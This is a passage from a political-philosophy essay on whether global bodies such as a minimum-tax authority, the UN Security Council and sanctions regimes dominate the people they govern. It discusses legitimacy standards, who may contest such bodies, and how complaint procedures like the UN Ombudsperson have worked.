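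This result is peculiar on a strict agential view. The race involved no domination among the fifty states, so an authority that the poor states do not control can only add domination. Republicans who hold this view can still support a minimum tax, because a government short of money cannot pay for the labour inspectors and courts that protect its citizens from employers and creditors, who are clearly agents. That is a good argument, but it makes the authority's value depend on how governments spend the money and gives the voters no grounds to complain about losing their policy.

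Structural theorists have the opposite problem. They can say directly what was wrong with the race to cut corporate taxes, but an authority created to end it may itself become a dominating agent. Ronzoni identifies this tension between bringing informal power under institutional control and avoiding concentrations of power. Sometimes people can reduce the tension by weakening the structure instead of governing it. Ronzoni notes that republicans have also used non-domination to justify cutting institutional ties, as in secession and decolonisation. For instance, if every state taxed companies according to their sales to its residents, a firm would save little by moving its headquarters, and no authority would need to set anyone's rate. States would still have to agree on how to count sales, and somebody would have to settle disputes about it, but that is much less power than setting a minimum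 rate.

Hybrid accounts try to include both agents and structures. Gädeke's combines interpersonal with systemic domination. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* sketches another, in which a powerful agent dominates a vulnerable one but, if their relationship has a structural element, is not necessarily to blame for holding that power. Under this account, voters would be able to demand an end to a firm's power without having to show that its directors are at fault.

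These accounts solve part of the problem. Somebody always sustains a structure, so people who object to it have someone to address. Governments wrote the treaties that free the movement of capital and the laws that decide where profits count as earned, so citizens can press them to change both. But no government in the race can do this alone. People then know who shares the responsibility but still lack a body able to act on their complaint, and creating one brings back the danger that it will dominate them.

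This danger is no reason to prefer the agential view. Republicans have always faced it within the state, which protects citizens from private masters but may become their master itself, and they have not concluded that people should do without a state. The danger does affect how much power a new institution should have. North and South could sign a treaty that fixes a minimum of 20 per cent and changes only if both agree, which would leave hardly any discretion to abuse. Fifty states with different needs would probably want a minimum that somebody can adjust, with exceptions for the poorest, and the sixteen would then need a way to challenge the adjustments.

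## The case for judging global bodies by results and consent

On the republican view, the tax authority dominates the sixteen poor states unless they can effectively challenge it. Many philosophers and lawyers think this standard is too demanding for global institutions, or is the wrong one. The authority exists to stop a race that cost every government money. If it does so, respects basic rights and has the consent of the governments it binds, these critics don't think it lacks the right to rule merely because some members have little control over it.

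### A standard short of democracy

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane developed an influential version of this view in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argue that a legitimate institution has the right to make rules and to encourage compliance through penalties or rewards. Calling an institution legitimate lets people who disagree about justice support it for moral reasons. For example, some governments think trade rules should favour poor countries, while others think the rules should treat all countries alike. If each withheld support until it got the rules it thought just, there would be no trade body, and progress towards justice needs effective institutions.

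Buchanan and Keohane propose what they call the Complex Standard after rejecting three simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of all states cannot make a body legitimate, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is not enough either. A weak democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, voters have little influence over officials at the end of a long chain of delegation, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would address that neglect, but the world has neither a global public that debates common questions nor the institutions to give it control.

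| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ongoing consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence |
| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of change |
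| Institutional integrity | Its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and main goals |
| Epistemic virtues | It produces reliable information, gives it in usable form to those who hold it to account, and lets outsiders contest its goals and the terms of its accountability |

There is a strong presumption that a global body needs democratic consent, but a few states may stay outside without undermining its legitimacy. A body has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more it meets the standards of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity, and the better it meets each one. It can fail one or two of these and remain legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, doing without it would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the resources and political will to correct the failing.

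The epistemic virtues matter because outsiders can seldom observe directly how well an institution performs, but they can usually tell whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare a body that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Their argument also relies on campaigners and researchers who each hold a few pieces of information. Officials cannot predict when somebody will put the pieces together, so they have a reason to behave well all the time. The standard does not require everyone affected to take part.

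### Applying it to the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that every member state must apply, and it can authorise war. Its five permanent members each have a veto. Democracies have stayed in the UN and still fund it, but this is weak evidence that they consent to the Council's present form, because abolishing the veto would need the agreement of the states that hold it.

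The Security Council's record on moral acceptability is mixed. Its sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s threatened ordinary Iraqis with malnutrition, and the UN set up the Oil-for-Food Programme partly to prevent this. The attempt counts in the Council's favour because the criterion concerns whether a body persists in injustice.

But the Oil-for-Food programme is also the main evidence against the Security Council's integrity. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614. According to Buchanan and Keohane, more than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most serious charge was that neither the Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own procedures for accountability. The Council also claims to stop large-scale violations of human rights,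 yet any permanent member can block action against itself or an ally.

The Council probably passes the test of comparative benefit, because the likely alternative is great powers acting without any common forum. Its openness is harder to assess. An independent committee under Paul Volcker published a detailed account of the Oil-for-Food frauds in 2005, but much of the Council's bargaining is private.

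Since the Council fails on integrity, its legitimacy depends on the exception for bodies that can correct themselves. That exception may cover the management of sanctions, which the Council can reform whenever it likes. The exception is much harder to extend to the veto, because the states that could correct this failing benefit from it.

A republican will notice that most of these tests concern how a body behaves and what it reveals. They let outsiders criticise the body but do not require that anyone have the power to overturn its decisions. In Pettit's terms, outsiders are more like readers writing to a newspaper than like its editor. Buchanan and Keohane leave sanctions mainly to national legislatures, so people without a democratic government depend on campaigners taking an interest in them. A body that published everything and changed course whenever its critics persuaded it could still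 dominate people, as a kind and well-informed master does.

Buchanan and Keohane can answer that they claim less for a legitimate institution than theorists usually claim for a state. People have reasons to comply with the institution, or at least not to obstruct it, even when they disagree with a particular rule. But they need not obey every rule, and the institution gains no general right to coerce them. A body with less power than a state needs less control. This answer works well for an agency that publishes technical standards but poorly for the UN Security Council, which can authorise war. Buchanan and Keohane also point out that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from the same states dominating within them. Republicans who withhold recognition from every imperfect body could therefore leave weak states worse off by the republican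 standard.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers authority from the position of the person who has to obey. His service conception, which he restates and revises in *The Problem of Authority*, explains how one person could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. Owens explains in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that letting someone else decide may make you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.

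Suppose an agency tells governments when to close their ports during an outbreak. One government makes the right choice in 6 outbreaks out of 10 on its own, and would be right in 9 if it always followed the agency. On Raz's account, the agency then has authority over that government on this question, even if nobody voted for the agency or consented to it. If the government obeyed only when it already agreed, it would act as it would have alone and still be right in only 6. The agency's order must therefore replace the government's own weighing of the reasons. The agency gains no authority over schools, and none over a country whose own experts do better than it does.

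Republicans can reply that a shrewd master may manage his slave's money better than the slave would, but this does not entitle him to manage it. Kenneth Himma makes the same point in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, arguing that being smarter gives you no right to tell me what to do. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz supplies the wrong kind of reasons. A pensioner might do better by following her neighbour's investment advice, but she does not wrong him by ignoring it.

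Raz has a partial defence in his independence condition, under which an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker with an excellent record still has no authority over whom you marry. Republicans could say that a people's government is, like marriage, a matter people should decide for themselves. But Scherz reports in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* that Raz concedes the condition frames this problem without solving it. If the condition protects equal control over common decisions, the service conception comes close to republicanism. If it does not, the shrewd master is hard to rule out as a legitimate authority.

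Scherz also answers governments that want to decide everything for themselves. Few of a state's decisions concern only itself, whereas many of an individual's do. A government that keeps its ports open during an outbreak risks its neighbours' lives as well as its own citizens'. She argues that all states have reasons to join and comply with common arrangements that secure the equal autonomy of their own citizens and of other peoples. This argument rebuts a claim to be left alone but not a claim to share control of the agency, and Scherz thinks the legitimacy of political institutions depends to a considerable degree on whether they are democratic.

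Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) doubts that they can meet this condition. In the outbreak example, somebody must have counted the 9 good decisions out of 10, and if only the agency holds the records, governments have to trust its word. An independent auditor could fix that but would not help where people disagree about what a good decision is. Closing a port may save lives and put dockers out of work, and records of past closures cannot show how many lost jobs are too many. The service conception therefore suits global bodies best where their subjects agree on the aim and can measure success, as they largely do in air safety.

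### A fair association of states

Christiano holds that how states reach an agreement matters as well as what it achieves. In *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order*, Martí describes Christiano's model as a fair democratic association of states and a heavily qualified form of statism. Its moral basis is individuals, who all have claims on one another in a deeply interdependent world. In *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, Álvarez writes that legitimacy in this model passes from individuals to their states and then, through the states' consent, to international organisations.

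Consent works as a standard only if governments represent their people and negotiate on fair terms. Developing countries complained that rich ones drove hard bargains in the conferences that led to the WTO, and Christiano develops egalitarian principles of fair negotiation to explain what was wrong with that. Even if every government signs freely, the countries that would lose most by staying out of an agreement have the least bargaining power, and the right to leave also does them the least good.

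Critics have suggested that someone with Christiano's democratic and cosmopolitan commitments ought to want global institutions organised like a democratic state. Christiano replies that a system based on a qualified requirement of voluntary agreement is not incoherent. The requirement must be qualified because, if consent were always required, a country could benefit from other countries' cuts in pollution while refusing to make any itself.

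Republicans can accept the demand for fairness but, like Pettit, doubt that voluntary membership gives enough control. A parliament that ratified a treaty thirty years ago has not agreed to everything that officials and judges have since done under it, and people whose government does not represent them never agreed to the treaty at all. Christiano's defenders could propose that states renew their consent regularly, perhaps to each important rule, but a body that depended on such renewals would be too weak to protect small states from large ones.

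Hardly any existing organisation arose from a fair negotiation between equals, so a strict version of Christiano's test would disqualify most of them. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016) argues against him that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement. This is sensible for a body that vaccinates children, but it gives the body no reason to correct the unfairness.

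### When control costs too much

The hardest case for republicans arises when control makes a body too slow to prevent a disaster. Suppose any government can suspend the outbreak agency's orders for ten days while a tribunal hears the government's objection. If infections double every five days, 1,000 cases become 4,000 before the tribunal rules, and by then the disease may be impossible to contain. Many people then lose their health, their savings or a functioning government, and, as Lovett argues, desperate need drives people into domination. An agency that governments can contest may therefore leave people less free, in the republican sense, than an effective agency that nobody can challenge.

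Pettit cannot easily dismiss this, since his 1997 book treats non-domination as a goal that institutions should promote. The argument has less force against Gädeke, who refuses to offset the domination of a people against gains in individual freedom. But when a collapsed state may fall under a foreign power, a people's freedom is at risk either way, and some weighing seems unavoidable.

The republican's best answer is to change the agency's design. The ten days' delay comes from letting a complaint suspend the order. The tribunal could instead hear the complaint while the port stays closed, then reopen the port and award compensation if the agency was wrong. Orders could lapse after a month unless the member states renewed them. The agency could then act at once, and the dockers could still challenge its orders. Contestation might also improve the agency's decisions, for instance if a port's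 doctors could show that the supposed cases came from a faulty test. The agency would still exist after the outbreak, so people would need some way to stop it from closing a critic's port on a pretext.

This removes much of the conflict between control and effectiveness, though some remains. A review after the event cannot undo an air strike, and an inspectorate that had to disclose its informants would soon lose them. The exception that Buchanan and Keohane allow for grim circumstances gives a reasonable test in such cases, but an agency that judged for itself how grim the alternative was could extend its powers by exaggerating the danger. Someone outside the agency must be able to reject its assessment, so even the argument from catastrophe does not support a body that nobody can challenge.

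The deeper disagreement appears once questions of design and evidence are settled. Two outbreak agencies could make identical decisions and be equally reliable, while governments and their citizens control only one of them. On a strictly instrumental reading of Raz, neither agency is better. Buchanan and Keohane want contestation largely because people are currently uncertain what global justice requires, so without that uncertainty they would lose most of their reason to prefer the controlled agency. They would still have some reason to prefer it, because they also value treating people as beings who are guided by reasons. Republicans hold that people under the uncontrolled agency are unfree.

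Other theorists also value control for its own sake. Christiano and Scherz both start from the equal standing of persons, and Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that sound outcomes cannot completely explain democratic authority. Even so, control need not outweigh every other value. A republican may accept an uncontestable order for a month to stop an epidemic and still count the month as a loss of freedom. Someone who regards control only as a safeguard will give it up whenever auditors can provide the same reliability more cheaply. If an audit showed that the minimum tax had raised revenue in all fifty states, that person would have little reason to object, but the sixteen poor states would still want a way to challenge the rate.

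## Who is entitled to contest a global authority

The sixteen poor states belong to the tax authority, so few people would deny them a hearing. But others may have as much at stake. If the minimum rate drives a factory out of one of those states, the factory's workers lose their jobs, and cotton growers in a country that never joined the authority may lose their best customer. Republicans who want global bodies to be contestable have to say which of these people may contest a decision. Democratic theorists have mostly discussed the related question of who may vote, and only some of their answers also apply to who may complain.

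### A question that no vote can settle

Suppose the government of an island calls a referendum on independence. Somebody first has to decide whether only the islanders or the whole country may vote, and this choice could determine the result. Putting the choice to a vote would raise the same question about who may vote on it, and so on without end. Theorists call this the boundary problem, and Pettit's membership problem is its counterpart for international bodies.

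Two principles offer ways to decide who may contest a global authority. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to Justinian's law code, which held that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form in 1970, thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. It also troubled him, because a Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because the results affected them profoundly.

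The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds it in Olympe de Gouges's argument during the French Revolution that if women could mount the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. Within a state, this principle and the all-affected principle mostly give the same people a say. They differ when a decision harms people who never have to obey it.

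### How the affected become everyone

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007) that the all-affected principle, applied consistently, gives almost everybody a vote. He begins by observing that who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a government can either flood a valley to make a reservoir or do nothing and leave a town short of water. Building the reservoir changes the lives of the villagers and the townspeople, but doing nothing changes nobody's life. A principle that counts only actual changes would therefore give nobody a vote if the government did nothing, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over.

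The principle must therefore include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But choosing which options to propose is itself a decision. The money for the reservoir could have paid for a hospital in another province or vaccines in another country, and someone chose not to propose these. So anyone who might have gained from a different proposal has a claim to vote on what to propose. In a passage that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin concludes that the ideal arrangement would give almost everyone "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepts that this is impractical and looks for arrangements that come close to it.

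Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries and that Goodin's version leaves none to draw. Approximating the ideal does not help either. If all of humanity cannot vote on a local school, it doesn't follow that the whole country should decide instead of the town just because the country contains more people.

Goodin's step from options to possible proposals is also weaker for an international body than for a government. A river authority that may only license wells and release water from dams cannot build hospitals, so its founding treaty limits whom it can affect. His argument then applies mainly to the founders, who could have written a different treaty. It gives outsiders a strong claim to a say in the authority's purpose but a much weaker claim to vote on each release of water.

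Including people with no stake in a decision can harm those who have one, although Goodin thinks it does not. If a decision matters to 1,000 people and a million others also vote, he expects the million to vote at random and cancel one another out, because they have no reason to prefer either side. But if a million people voted by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides would typically be several hundred votes or more, and an option favoured by 600 of the 1,000 would win only about 58 per cent of the time. Lagerspetz objects, more realistically, that people with little at stake often vote from trivial interests, mistakes or old prejudices, so the million can decide the outcome against the wishes of the 1,000.

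### People under orders

*Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) shows that a principle based on subjection can include foreigners, although such a principle seems to admit fewer people. Abizadeh argues that coercion always subjects one person to the will of another, even if it leaves her plenty of good options. The people whom a state coerces must therefore be able to take part in the process that justifies the coercion. Being able to reasonably accept the state's laws is not enough, because an enlightened autocrat's laws might pass this test. States coerce foreigners as well as citizens at their borders, with police dogs, detention and deportation. Abizadeh concludes that a state has a democratic right to control its borders alone only if institutions that also give foreigners a voice have granted it that right.

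Abizadeh argues that there is no ready-made people whose will could justify political power. Power has to be justified to everyone subject to it, so in principle the demos has no boundary. Borders can still exist on this view. His example is the border between Ontario and Manitoba, which is open and jointly controlled through federal institutions.

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser moved from the all-affected to the all-subjected principle in *Scales of Justice* (2008), because in a connected world almost anything affects almost anyone. She considers people subject to any structure that sets the ground rules for their dealings with one another, which can be a trade body or a lending agency as well as a state.

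Critics doubt that the all-subjected principle is narrower than the all-affected principle. Goodin notes, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that states claim the right to punish anyone who counterfeits their currency anywhere in the world, and that many now make similar claims about planning terrorism. On a literal reading, billions of foreigners are subject to these laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest that the principle's difficulties might best be resolved by treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

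The British political theorist David Miller answers the point about counterfeiting in an essay collected in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). He argues that subjection matters when it shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others, and that few people's lives are shaped by another country's law on forged banknotes. He also argues, in terms republicans will recognise, that subjection carries a risk of domination and that being able to speak and vote gives people some protection against it. However, he has long denied that border controls coerce foreigners, because in his view they prevent people from doing one thing but do not force them to do any other.

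### Why Miller wants bounded peoples

Miller thinks both principles are too narrow because they address who should decide but treat as already settled where the decisions apply and which issues they cover. If a city's traffic policy sends its lorries through a neighbouring village, the villagers could get votes in the city, the city could absorb the village, or the region could take over lorry policy. The right choice depends on which would work best as a democracy.

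He judges this by political equality and solidarity. On any single question the losers do not affect the result, but over many decisions in a stable group most people win some of the time, provided members' interests overlap enough to prevent a lasting majority. Solidarity leads people to obey laws they voted against and makes majorities reluctant to push through policies that others could not bear. Both values count against gathering a new set of voters for each issue, and they often favour existing states.

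Miller also gives examples of people who have a great deal at stake in a decision but no claim to make it. Job applicants are deeply affected by the choice of candidate, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly argues that the case for global democracy does not make clear what is supposed to be wrong with being affected.

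The examples make a convincing case against giving affected people a vote, but not against giving them a right to complain. A job applicant who learns that the committee ignored its own criteria, or gave the job to the chairman's nephew, should be able to have the decision reviewed because her interests were at stake. Miller accepts that affected people can demand that a decision-making body give their interests due consideration, and sometimes that it consult them. From a republican standpoint, this demand gives them little protection unless someone can enforce it.

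### One river and three groups of people

An international river authority might make rules that bind 5 million people. They would need its permission to draw water, and it could fine them. Its dams would also change the water supply of 2 million people outside its territory who do not have to obey it. Because irrigated farms in the basin export grain, its decisions would slightly change food prices for a billion others. Different principles for deciding who gets a vote would include different groups.

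| Principle | 5 million whom the rules bind | 2 million whose water changes | 1 billion food buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected, any effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All-affected, serious effects only | Yes | Yes | No |
| All-affected, possible effects (Goodin) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and perhaps many others |
| All-subjected, coercion (Abizadeh) | Yes | Only if the authority also coerces them | No |
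| All-subjected, ground rules (Fraser) | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

If everyone the authority affects has an equal vote, the food buyers have more than 99 per cent of the votes. If only 50.5 per cent of them wanted cheaper grain and the rest opposed it, the margin of 10 million votes would still be larger than the number of people who depend on the river.

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) proposes instead to weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects her. Suppose a decision would cost each of the 5 million $200 a year, each of the 2 million $400, and each of a billion food buyers $1. The 5 million and the food buyers would then have about 36 per cent of the votes each, and the 2 million, who would lose the most per person, about 29 per cent. Weighting helps the 2 million a great deal, but the food buyers' tiny interests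 still add up to more than theirs. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, as Goodin points out in his chapter.

Counting only serious effects excludes the food buyers and leaves 7 million voters. The 2 million may still lose by 5 to 2 whenever the two groups' interests conflict, so they could become a sticky minority. Miller's approach also suggests other remedies for them. The authority's territory could expand to include them, so that they also share in its benefits, or a treaty between the states could fix the minimum flow so that the authority no longer decides it. But Miller's approach does not settle who chooses among these remedies, and if the 2 million have no part in the choice, the original difficulty returns.

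Giving too many people a right to complain does less harm than giving too many people a vote, because each additional voter reduces the weight of the others. A farmer outside the basin can ask a tribunal to review a release of water without gaining any influence over well licences inside it. The authority can therefore let the 2 million complain solely because they are affected. If their complaints can succeed, this right may protect them better than a vote they would always lose. To put a new subject on the agenda, they would still need something like Bohman's power to initiate deliberation.

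The food buyers' claim is harder to judge. If only one in 10,000 complained each year, the tribunal would have 100,000 cases. Under the republican test, their claim depends on what the authority is able to do to them, which may be more than it usually does. An authority that can only slightly change the price of bread has no power over their basic choices. If it could withhold a large part of the world's grain, they would have a strong claim to contest its decisions, even if it had never done so. Like Goodin, republicans count possible effects, but only those within the authority's power.

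Some theorists would not call a right to complain democratic. The political theorist Anna Stilz defines the all-affected principle as a right to take part in the decision, by voting or some other direct influence, and distinguishes it from broader ideas that would let people plead their case or have an advocate. This distinction suggests an answer to the dispute between the principles. Being bound by an authority is a good reason for people to have a share in running it, and being seriously at its mercy, even without being bound by it, is a good reason for them to have the power to challenge it.

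### Whom courts will hear

Courts have their own rules on who may bring a case, known as rules of standing. Under the European Union's treaties, a person who challenges an act addressed to someone else must usually show that the act is of direct and individual concern to them. In *Plaumann* (1963), an importer challenged the European Commission's refusal to let West Germany reduce its duty on clementines from outside the Community. The Court of Justice required the importer to show that the decision affected it because of qualities peculiar to it, or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else. The importer failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

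Families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji met the same obstacle when they sued over the EU's 2030 target for cutting emissions, which they considered too weak. They argued that drought, heat and floods harmed each of them differently. The Court of Justice held in *Carvalho* (2021) that this did not set them apart as the *Plaumann* test requires. The test follows neither principle, since neither being bound nor being badly harmed is enough. Perversely, the more people an act harms in the same way, the harder it is for any of them to sue. People can still ask a national court to refer a question about an EU act, and since 2009 they have needed to show only direct concern to challenge some acts that need no further implementation. The 2 million people outside the river basin would fail the *Plaumann* test because they all lose water in the same way.

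The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears claims that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (April 2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court refused to hear the four women's individual claims on this point because individuals must show that climate change exposes them to especially intense harm and that they have a pressing need for individual protection, and the four had not met this test. It heard the association's claim because such a body may act for people in the country whom climate change threatens, even if none of them could have sued alone. It then found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

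On the same day, the Court rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which six young people from Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others. It held that the other states had no jurisdiction over the applicants, although those states' emissions contributed to the heat and fires in Portugal. The claim against Portugal failed because the applicants had not first gone to the Portuguese courts.

*Duarte Agostinho* follows the all-subjected principle closely. *KlimaSeniorinnen* combines the two principles. A claimant must first be under the state's jurisdiction, and within that group the Court looks at effects and lets an organisation speak for many people affected in similar ways. Such representation is a sensible way to deal with large numbers, and the river tribunal could allow it for the food buyers. But the *KlimaSeniorinnen* approach would not help the 2 million if they live across a border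 from whoever controls the dams.

The Court has followed the same approach in later rulings. In *Cannavacciuolo* (January 2025), which concerned the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, it heard complaints from residents of the polluted towns but not from the associations, because the special rule for climate cases did not apply. In *Greenpeace Nordic* (October 2025), about Norwegian licences to look for oil in the Barents Sea, it heard complaints from two organisations but not from the individuals, and found no violation.

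The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2017 advisory opinion. It said that people harmed across a border come under the jurisdiction of the state where the harm began if that state effectively controls the activities that caused it. This is close to the all-affected principle, but limited by control, and it would include the 2 million. It is also the rule that best fits republican concerns, since it depends on who has power over the claimant, regardless of borders.

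### People whom no government represents

Both principles give individuals claims, and a body that hears only governments can leave many individuals out. Suppose 1 million of the 5 million people in the basin live under a military junta. The junta's delegate votes in their name and may approve a dam that floods their villages. A right to complain directly, which some World Bank and United Nations procedures give, lets them oppose the dam without the junta's permission. Since the junta could still punish them, they would also need a way to complain in confidence or through an organisation abroad.

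Stateless people have no government to speak for them, and traditional international law relied on states to press claims for their own nationals. The all-subjected principle gives stateless people a claim to a say where they live. A stateless woman in the basin needs a licence for her well, as her neighbours do, so she has the same claim as they have. Stateless people are in a worse position at a border. Abizadeh recalls the Jews who fled the Nazis on the ship *St. Louis*, which Cuba and the United States turned away. On Miller's view, each country prevented the passengers from doing one thing, but that distinction does little for people who have nowhere else to go. His defence of bounded peoples is least convincing for those whom every country may refuse to admit.

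Future people cannot vote or complain, so they cannot control any authority that exists now. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover them. Someone may speak for their interests, but representation gives a say only to those who can authorise their representatives. In Bowman's collection, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proposes "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. He finds that some versions of the all-affected principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. That would turn a theory about who should have power into one about which outcomes are best, which many of its supporters would not accept.

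The European Court of Human Rights recognised in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that future generations will bear a heavy burden from decisions in which they can take no part, but the association it admitted acts for people alive today. Republicans can ask that future people be able to contest an authority's use of power once they are alive, which is a more modest demand than a vote for the unborn. An authority could meet it by building dams that its successors can remove and keeping a tribunal open to whoever later lives by the river. Later contestation cannot bring back a species that a dam wipes out, so irreversible decisions call for a higher standard of justification than others.

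### An authority whose reach is universal

Goodin imagines a country cut off from the rest of the world, such as Japan shortly before Commodore Perry arrived. Its laws and policies bind and affect only its own inhabitants, so the all-subjected and all-affected principles include exactly the same people. The same would be true of an authority that gave orders to everyone on earth, because everyone would be both subject to it and affected by it.

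The principles would still disagree about how much say each person should have. In his 2024 chapter, Goodin defends equal votes for bodies that decide many different issues, because people with a lot at stake on one issue will have little at stake on another. He doubts this works for a special-purpose body such as a water board. A universal authority with a single task would have the same difficulty. If it only managed fish stocks, the votes of people inland would count as much as those of coastal villagers who depend on fishing.

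An actor can also affect everyone without subjecting everyone to its authority. Fung and Gray discuss *Termination Shock* (2021), a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions gain and others get worse storms. Foreign governments have no democratic way to influence him, so they send spies and, in one case, soldiers. The billionaire gives no orders to anyone outside his project, so a strict all-subjected principle would leave almost everyone without a say, whereas the all-affected principle would include the whole world. Fraser could reply that he is setting the conditions under which everyone lives, which is subjection in a looser sense. Republicans have a more direct reason to side with the all-affected principle here, because a man who can change the weather over other people's farms has power over them even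 if he never gives them orders.

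## How complaints against global bodies have worked

Rules about who may complain protect people only if complaints can change decisions. Several global bodies have heard complaints for decades, so we can check whether challengers with a good case got decisions changed as of right or only when powerful states agreed.

| Body | Who can complain | Who decides | What follows if the complaint succeeds |
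|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State | Any listed person or organisation | An Ombudsperson recommends, and a committee of the Security Council's 15 members can overrule | The name comes off after 60 days unless the committee or the Council decides otherwise |
| World Bank | Two or more people whom a Bank project harms or threatens, or their representative | The Inspection Panel investigates, and the Bank's board decides | Staff propose an action plan, but complainants have no right to a remedy |
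| World Trade Organization (WTO), until December 2019 | Member governments | A panel, then three members of the Appellate Body | The ruling binds, and the winner may impose trade sanctions if the loser ignores it |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan conditions | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

### Names on a list

In 1999 the Security Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and it later extended the sanctions to Al-Qaida and people associated with it. Any state can propose a name, and the sanctions committee adds it if none of its members objects, without hearing the person concerned. Under the resolution now in force (UN Security Council 2024), UN officials notify the person's home state only after publishing the name, and that state must then inform the person. The name is kept secret until publication because someone with advance warning could move the money. Listed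 people can use their own savings to pay for food, rent, medicine or a lawyer only after the committee has received notice and had three working days to object.

At first, getting off the list depended on diplomacy. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin because of their links to a money-transfer network. Two came off in 2002 after the Swedish government took up their case with the United States, which had proposed the names, but the third stayed on until 2006. Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman, lived in an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres inside Switzerland and could not leave it because the Swiss enforced the travel ban. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but he stayed on the list until 2009.

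The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that reproduced the UN list. Kadi challenged the regulation in the EU courts. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could review EU laws even when they carried out the Security Council's orders. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because nobody had told him the evidence against him or heard his side, but it let the freeze continue for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent him the committee's short summary of reasons, received his comments and kept his assets frozen, so Kadi sued again. The UN committee removed him from its list in October 2012. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has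 a solid factual basis, and it found that the EU had produced no evidence to support them.

Kadi won in Europe by legal right, without depending on anyone's favour. The EU's judges had no authority over the UN list, but their rulings meant that European governments might be unable to obey both their own courts and the Security Council, which gave the Council a strong reason to improve its procedure. Kadi could bring this pressure because he had assets in a place with independent courts. A listed person whose home and savings were in a country without such courts could not have done so.

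The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009, and since 2011 the Ombudsperson's recommendations to remove a name from the sanctions list have taken effect by default. Listed people can apply directly, in any language and without a lawyer, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*. The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, questions the petitioner, usually in person, and judges whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions committee can keep the name only if all 15 members agree within 60 days. A single member can also refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member could probably veto the removal.

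In the latest full count, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil*, the Ombudsperson at the time, the Malaysian judge Richard Malanjum (2025), reports that the office had accepted 112 petitions since its creation. Of the 105 that had completed the procedure, 72 succeeded and 33 failed, a success rate of about 69 per cent. The UN Security Council (2021) had earlier published a count of 62 successes in 84 cases. Only 10 of the next 21 petitions succeeded, which may mean that the weakest listings came off first, although the numbers are too small to be sure. The success rate doesn't show how many listings were mistaken, because someone who did support Al-Qaida can come off the list after breaking with it.

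The Ombudsperson does not decide whether the original listing was justified. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, acknowledges that the listed person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". The five most recent cases to end by March 2025 each took twelve to fourteen months, and the assets stayed frozen throughout. A fair system that acts first and hears objections later would be faster and would compensate people the committee listed by mistake.

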